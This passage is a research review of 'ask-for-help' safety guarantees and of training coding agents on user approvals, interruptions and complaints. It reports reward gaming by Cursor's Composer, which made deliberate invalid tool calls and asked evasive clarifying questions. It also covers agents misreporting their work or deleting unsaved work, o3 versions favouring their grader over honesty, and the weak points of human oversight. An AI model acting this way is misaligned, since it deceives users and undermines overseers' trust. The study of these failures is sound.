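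Both actions are judged in the current situation. If L is 0.01 per metre, a robot that copies advice it received half a metre away adds at most 0.005 to its risk.

### Why rare questions can be fatal

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that for any such agent there are environments where its regret approaches 1 as runs get longer, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

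The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The risk is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next, and local generalization still holds.

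Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a run lasts a million steps, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess there. If half its guesses are wrong, it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Each risky action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing the agent, and the average is 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving is about e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

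With a million sections, each mistake would be so minor that the agent would survive more often than not, while with only 500, the agent could ask in every one. The proof uses a number of sections well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps, which is always possible for long runs if the agent asks in a shrinking share of steps.

### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The agent can do much better if the mentor's answers in some situations narrow down what the mentor would do in others. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a fixed distance. Once the mentor has braked for an obstacle at 10 metres, the agent knows the mentor would also brake at 5 metres.

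The *VC dimension* of a class of policies measures how far this goes. It is the largest number of situations in which the policies could produce every possible combination of two actions. Braking rules of this kind have a VC dimension of 1, because none brakes at 10 metres but not at 5. In the example with 10,000 sections, every combination across the sections is possible, so the dimension is at least 10,000. It keeps growing as the runs in the proof get longer.

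Plaut, Zhu and Russell's positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that has finite VC dimension. The situations must also be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't keep picking the one distance at which the agent is still unsure. Without that condition, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter requirement that even the braking rules don't meet.

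The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and does the following at every step:

1. It draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action the policy proposes.
2. It searches its records for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks, follows the answer and stores it.
3. If it finds one, it carries out the proposed action.

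At random times it also asks a question to check the candidates, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the search limits how much risk each one can add. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in a run and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total is at most 0.01. As runs get longer, the agent uses a stricter definition of "similar", and both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor go to zero. The search also prevents the robot at the stairwell from swerving on its own unless the mentor has swerved somewhere nearby.

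### When an action decides what comes next

In this model, the mentor and the agent face the same situations whatever the agent does, and safety is the only goal. Real agents also have work to do, and one action can make the rest of the work impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that earn reward, never get a reset and may enter places they can't leave.

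Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues first had to change how regret compares the agent with the mentor. In the "Heaven or Hell problem", an agent that chooses Hell gets the same low reward from every later action. If the comparison started from the agent's current state, all those later actions would count as perfect. They instead compare two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is then close to the maximum.

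They then prove that any method that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor:

shortfall in reward ≤ (T + 1) × total extra risk

Suppose each step can earn at most 1 point and the extra risk over 1,000 steps is 0.01. The agent then earns at most about 10 points less than the mentor, out of a possible 1,000.

The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. A payoff can represent the probability of staying out of any chosen set of places, and the agent behaves the same whichever set we pick afterwards. A guarantee for all payoffs therefore also limits how far the agent can stray from the places the mentor would visit. Avoiding catastrophe in one environment would not be enough, since a robot that stays in the mail room avoids catastrophe but does not deliver any mail.

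According to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. The new guarantee covers an unlimited number, but it needs a lot of questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

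Ignoring constant factors, an agent with n = 1 would ask roughly 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%. With n = 10, it would ask roughly 530,000, and the share would fall to 1% only in a run of 10^44 steps. For a camera image, n would be in the thousands. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient without risking disaster, but no robot will do so this way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover every region by asking.

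### What the mentor has to be like

The guarantees depend on the mentor answering every question before the situation changes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while a mentor thinks for two seconds. It would have to ask well ahead of the danger, or be able to stop safely first.

An agent without a mentor, like the one Liaw and Plaut study, has to abstain when it is unsure. It trusts situations close to familiar ones, tries its usual policy there, and stops wherever the results already show that acting does harm. This works if enough situations are close to familiar ones. If all of them are far from familiar ones, acting might earn a point every time or bring an enormous loss on the first attempt, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. It therefore has to abstain forever, whereas an agent with a mentor could find out by asking once.

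The mentor must also give the same answer whenever the same situation comes up, which people don't always do. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people often seemed to solve a task differently from the robot they were correcting, and two mentors might well differ in the same way. A single wrong answer can do lasting damage, because the agent stores it and may later use it to justify the same action in a nearby situation without asking again.

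Finally, the mentor has to be safe. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that copies a reckless mentor perfectly has zero regret. If the mentor's payoff is 0.9999 per step, a run of 10,000 steps ends in catastrophe 63% of the time, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will do better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but the agent is guaranteed no more reward than the mentor gets.

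### When the agent doesn't notice that something is new

The theorems also assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how an agent behaves without a mentor. They used PPO to train the agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training, but it could be anywhere in the test. In the test, the agent jumped over the coin and kept running right. It had learned to run to the right-hand end, which worked as well in training as learning to fetch the coin.

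The researchers then let the agent ask for help from a mentor, a second program trained on the new levels. In one set of methods, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take, for instance when its most probable action had a low probability. With these methods, the agent got more coins than one that never asked, even with few questions. But it asked most of its questions at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

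An agent that asked equally often, but at random, did significantly better. Random asking also did about as well as Deep SVDD, a standard method for detecting unusual observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because more of them came early in the level, before the mistake.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask. Developers can't normally do this, because they don't have the new situations in advance. Both programs did far better than asking at random. The one given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay.

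Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network didn't represent the coin. The coin's position had never affected the agent's reward, so nothing in training led the network to encode it. The distance between a level with the coin in the middle and a familiar level would then be zero in the network's representation, and the agent wouldn't ask for help even at the strictest threshold.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) widened the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent could ask for help only during the test, with a fixed penalty per step, and could also take back control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the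 19, so novelty detection's advantage in CoinRun isn't general.

The agent also needs a threshold, set before the test, for how unsure it must be to ask for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by having the trained agent act as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy act as the agent. They then chose the threshold that worked best in the simulation. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Even so, a program trained with access to the test and the expert often did much better than any of them, so current methods miss good moments to ask.

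The success of random asking is weak evidence that it would be safe where errors are irreversible. Both studies measured average reward, and an agent that misses a coin fails only one level. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps has a 90% chance of not asking at the one step where its action would kill somebody. The mentors were also programs that answered instantly and without fatigue, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people would cope with badly timed questions.

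### Asking out of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter's agent, which doesn't need a measure of similarity, considers many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best.

Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero, meaning none of its options looks safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the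 probability of asking falls to zero.

Their safety result covers events that nobody has described to the agent. Take a fall down the stairs, which has never happened. One possible model matches the real world exactly, except that after a fall all rewards are zero for ever. The agent's observations can't count against this model, because it differs from the truth only after a fall. If the model is among those the agent considers, causing a fall has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks. The probability that it ever causes the first fall itself is at most

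(1 − β) / initial probability of the model in which a fall ends all reward

With an initial probability of 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the formula gives 1%. With β = 0.99 it gives 10, which guarantees nothing, so the agent has to be extremely pessimistic about events it considers unlikely to matter.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Its caution doesn't prevent this, because the mentor has taken both actions before.

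Nobody can run this agent in a realistic environment, because it would have to keep track of far too many models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler design, though it too is impossible to compute exactly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it avoids new schemes, because they could raise its reward only slightly and, by its own estimate, might bring −L.

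A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, averaged over time, drops to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever, this average is at most 1 − (L + 1) × q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over. The agent plans as if it would never hand over control, much as a safely interruptible agent does, so it has no direct incentive to avoid its mentor.

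Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that could recognise the event. Their upper limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety grows in proportion to L, so protection against catastrophes that are complicated to describe could require a great many interventions.

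The mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn strategies it would be too cautious to try. The proofs use stretches of mentor control that become rarer but longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, after a million steps the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting such a stretch, and each lasts about 230 steps. The mentor is then in control about 70% of the time, falling to 10% only after some 50 billion steps. A developer could schedule less mentor control, but the published performance guarantee wouldn't cover it.

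Unlike the 2020 paper, *Golden Handcuffs* gives a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor. It also describes the design's limits. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never reach outcomes that its mentors lack the skill to reach first. The mentors must act safely even when they take over partway through something another policy began. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

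## Approvals and interruptions as training data for software agents

A coding agent that asks permission before running a command resembles an agent that asks its mentor, except that the person usually answers only yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it prompts the user to approve or reject an action. The user can also interrupt the agent, complain after it finishes, or say nothing.

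A company with many users can collect large numbers of approvals and interruptions at almost no cost, and use each as a label for what the agent did. The quality of the label depends on whether the user was paying attention and what they were reacting to.

### What an approval says about a command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test users' attention, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

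The testers also got worse with repetition, a decline called *approval fatigue*. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that checked the same commands blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length.

A rough calculation shows that a user's decision to approve or reject a command is weak evidence of whether the command is dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the harmless ones and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They then reject about 14 dangerous commands and 297 harmless ones. About 4% of the rejected commands are dangerous, compared with 0.9% of the approved ones, which is only slightly below the 1% rate among all proposed commands. If training software counted each approval as a reward, it would reward 86 of the 100 dangerous commands.

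The calculation takes the 97% from ordinary users and the 13.6% from testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the comparison to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its classifier, which gave it an interest in the result. Still, testers would have to be several times less attentive than ordinary users before an approval became good evidence of safety.

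Many users also avoid the prompts. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If a log recorded the resulting actions as approved, it would wrongly show that a user had decided on each one.

Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in ordinary language, which probably makes them easier to judge. But a rejection mostly shows that the user wanted something else, and it may be weak evidence that the plan was dangerous.

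In August 2026 the classifier became the default for individual and team subscribers. The agent returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, uses a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way, so only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. Users may pay more attention to a prompt they rarely see, but most of the recorded verdicts available for training now come from a program rather than a person.

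### Why experienced users interrupt more

Users don't stop supervising when they stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and its next stop.)

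Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It adds that the pattern could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and because the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. Whatever the cause, the number of overrides depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. An agent could be interrupted more often as its users gain experience, even if it isn't getting any worse.

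The company had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the five most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
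| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons make up 19% of interruptions and can apply even when the agent has done nothing wrong. A user who stops the agent because they already have what they need may be satisfied. Software that gave every interruption a reward of −1, as RLIF does for robots, would punish the agent in all these cases.

### How often users object, and to what

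*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. It was first released in April 2026 and held almost 18,000 sessions by September. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its finished work in about 46%.

Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds. In a *correction*, the user redirects the work, for example by pointing out a data field the agent overlooked. In a *rejection*, the user undoes or refuses the work. In a *failure report*, the user says something doesn't work, as when an agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the same fault.

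Interruptions often come just as the agent moves from planning to acting. The call that ends planning made up 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. The user has presumably seen the plan and wants to change it before the agent edits any code. If so, penalizing the last action would penalize leaving planning mode, although the user objected to the plan. The same problem arises when people supervising robots take over late.

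*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. The team searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for breakdowns that were evident from the developer's own words. They found 16,118 episodes, with about 0.05 per user message in command-line tools and 0.13 in code editors. Both rates are far below SWE-chat's 46%, partly because one episode can include several complaints and partly because the team discarded doubtful cases.

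Turning conversations into rewards automatically could introduce many errors. A language model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check discarded 46% of them. In some, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer didn't mind, and in others it had added facts that weren't in the log. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine.

An episode could count under more than one heading:

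| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or similar | 2.9% |

The most common cause, at 36%, was the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. In another 15% of episodes, the developer's instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, so the developer was partly responsible for the agent's mistake.

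### Danger, taste and changes of mind

Very few of these objections concerned serious harm. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only consequence was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved easily reversed damage. Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's version history and deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it.

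An agent should learn something different when a person overrides it to prevent danger than when they override it as a matter of taste, but the person may make the same click in both cases. The examples in the table come from Baumann and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues.

| What happened | Kind of objection | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted unsaved work | Danger | Never do this without permission |
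| It ran installation commands when the user had asked for an edit to a text file | Misunderstanding | What this request meant |
| It ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list | Taste, stated beforehand | Follow this user's preference, which others may not share |
| The user asked it to hide a command, then decided to remove the command entirely | Change of mind | Nothing about the earlier action, which was correct when the agent took it |

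Baumann and colleagues classify the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. Penalising the agent's earlier work in these sessions would penalise it for doing what it was told. Differences in taste cause a subtler error. When developers train one model on everybody's reactions, it learns the majority's taste and applies it to users who disagree.

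A click also doesn't show how bad an action was. Suppose a clean-up command is convenient 999 times out of 1,000 and destroys a week's work once. If each approval counts as +1 and each objection as −1, the command's average reward is 0.998, and training will strongly favour it. The developer has to add information about severity from another source. Otherwise the overrides reveal little about safety, because an agent could avoid nearly all of them and still be dangerous.

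### Why an accurate complaint may not help

Even an attentive user who explains an objection may be unable to say what caused the problem. Wang and Wang (2026) studied this in *The Observability Gap* with an agent that wrote scripts for Blender, a program for making 3D scenes. The agent had to place a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A person looked only at the resulting picture and checked that everything was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't overlap. The person's comments guided the agent's next attempt, and functions that worked were saved in a library for reuse.

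Three groups of runs differed in how detailed the instructions were. Each group made ten attempts and none succeeded. In the group with the most detailed instructions, three consecutive attempts show why:

1. The script checked every new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since trees and cars touch the ground, every position failed the check, and the script ran out of time before placing any. The person reported missing objects.
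2. The agent rewrote the script and left the house out of the collision checks. The trees and cars appeared, but they overlapped with the house, and the person reported the overlap.
3. The agent put every object back into the checks, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

Both complaints were accurate, but the picture couldn't show that the fault was in the list of objects to check, because the same visible symptom can have several causes in the code. Wang and Wang call this the *observability gap*. Each time the agent fixed one symptom, it brought back the other.

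They then added one code-specific instruction, to exclude the ground from collision checks. In each of three new tests, starting with an empty library, the agent produced a successful scene within three cycles.

The agent could evidently write the code once it knew the cause. But the hint gave away the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a user could have found it. The detailed instructions had also told the agent to check against all objects, which encouraged the mistake, although the groups with vaguer instructions failed too. The experiment used one task, one evaluator and one family of models, so it can't establish how common the problem is. Wang and Wang suggest showing the user some of the intermediate events, such as a message that the script ran out of time after repeated collisions.

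Logs of real sessions have a similar limit. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 27% of all episodes and in about half of those involving faulty code. A reward computed from such a complaint indicates that the result was bad but not which action caused it, so the training software has to spread the penalty over dozens of actions.

### What silence means

Silence is the most common reaction and the hardest to interpret. Robot-learning methods like Spencer and colleagues' treat behaviour as good enough if the supervisor doesn't intervene. By contrast, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an example of training a code-completion model in which the software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It does so even if the user is still reading the suggestion or has stepped away.

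Users also reject much of agents' work without saying so. In SWE-chat, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a *commit*, the saved version of the project, and users dropped about 30%. Sessions that users abandoned entirely may never reach the dataset, so the worst failures could be missing. Tang and colleagues likewise couldn't see mistakes that developers quietly fixed themselves.

Code that survives isn't necessarily good, either. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, 65% of its code reached a commit, compared with 56% when human and agent wrote the code together. But commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect better code or less scrutiny. If it reflects less scrutiny, rewarding the agent for code that survives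 partly rewards it for not being checked.

### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Some developers already train on live reactions. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

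0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The penalty for rejection teaches it when to stay silent, as well as what to suggest. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further edits elsewhere in the code.)

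The team used a policy-gradient method, which needs data from the model it is currently training, so they released new versions to users throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer useless ones to ignore.

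Code suggestions are well suited to learning from clicks. The user sees the whole suggestion and judges it within seconds, and a bad one does no harm unless the user accepts it. An agent that edits several files and runs commands gives its user much more to check.

### How an agent learned to avoid bad reactions

Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing the next version. A comparison on live users showed modest improvements. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

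The training also produced two unwanted behaviours. One involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes in order to act, such as a request to read a file. The software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so such an example could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a genuine attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding data can distort what an agent learns, and here it let the agent avoid difficult tasks by making broken calls. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

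The second behaviour seemed more benign. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, and Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked them in only about 3% of turns. But Composer's questions had become a way to avoid penalties, much as the lunar lander avoided overrides by hovering. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

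Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that it also makes exploitation harder to hide, because real users want their work done and will complain. Each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for failures that users notice, but less convincing for a hidden security flaw or a false claim that the tests passed. If the user believes the claim, the agent gets the same reaction as for honest work. The team caught the excessive questions by monitoring the agent's behaviour, so even a fairly visible problem needed a check besides the reward.

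### When a model sides with its grader

An agent trained on users' reactions might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever produces a good score. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the score rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The study examined several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training.

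The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the *grader*, the automatic process that scores the model's work, preferred one style of code while users preferred another, and the second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the grader's preference influenced the model more than the users' preference did. The researchers repeated this with the company's leadership in place of the users.

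Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives a more worrying example. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

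| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed would score well. It was more honest than the earlier version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under those conditions would have made it look like an improvement.

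o3's grader was not a crowd of live users, so this experiment doesn't show that training on their reactions has the same effect. Such training would, however, make the user's reaction part of the grading process, and a user can approve only of what they see. According to Højmark and colleagues, training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded, so training on a monitor's verdicts can make those verdicts less informative.

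### The case for using reactions anyway

The alternatives also have faults. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where a program can check whether the code passes its tests. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. A simulated user reproduces any mistaken assumptions its designers made about users, and an agent can learn to satisfy it without becoming useful to anyone. Live reactions, by contrast, come from the people and projects that the agent will serve.

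Tests also miss much of what users complain about. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints and inaccurate reports rather than faulty code. One explanation they offer is that training rewards working code and finished tasks, which are easy to measure, more than obedience to a developer's particular instructions. If a user asks the agent to leave one file alone and nobody has written a test for that, the user's objection may be the only record that the agent changed it.

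Conversation logs often show fairly clearly when an agent has failed to follow instructions. When the researchers attributed an episode to this kind of failure, the log contained direct evidence for it in 94% of cases. The instruction, the action and the complaint are all in the same conversation, so a developer doesn't have to guess whether the user changed their mind. With faulty code, the log often doesn't show the cause, but a test can detect the fault.

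Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A finished result is easier to judge, and the user will probably consider it more carefully than the fiftieth permission prompt. But this feedback comes after hours of work and thousands of actions, very few of which the user will have seen.
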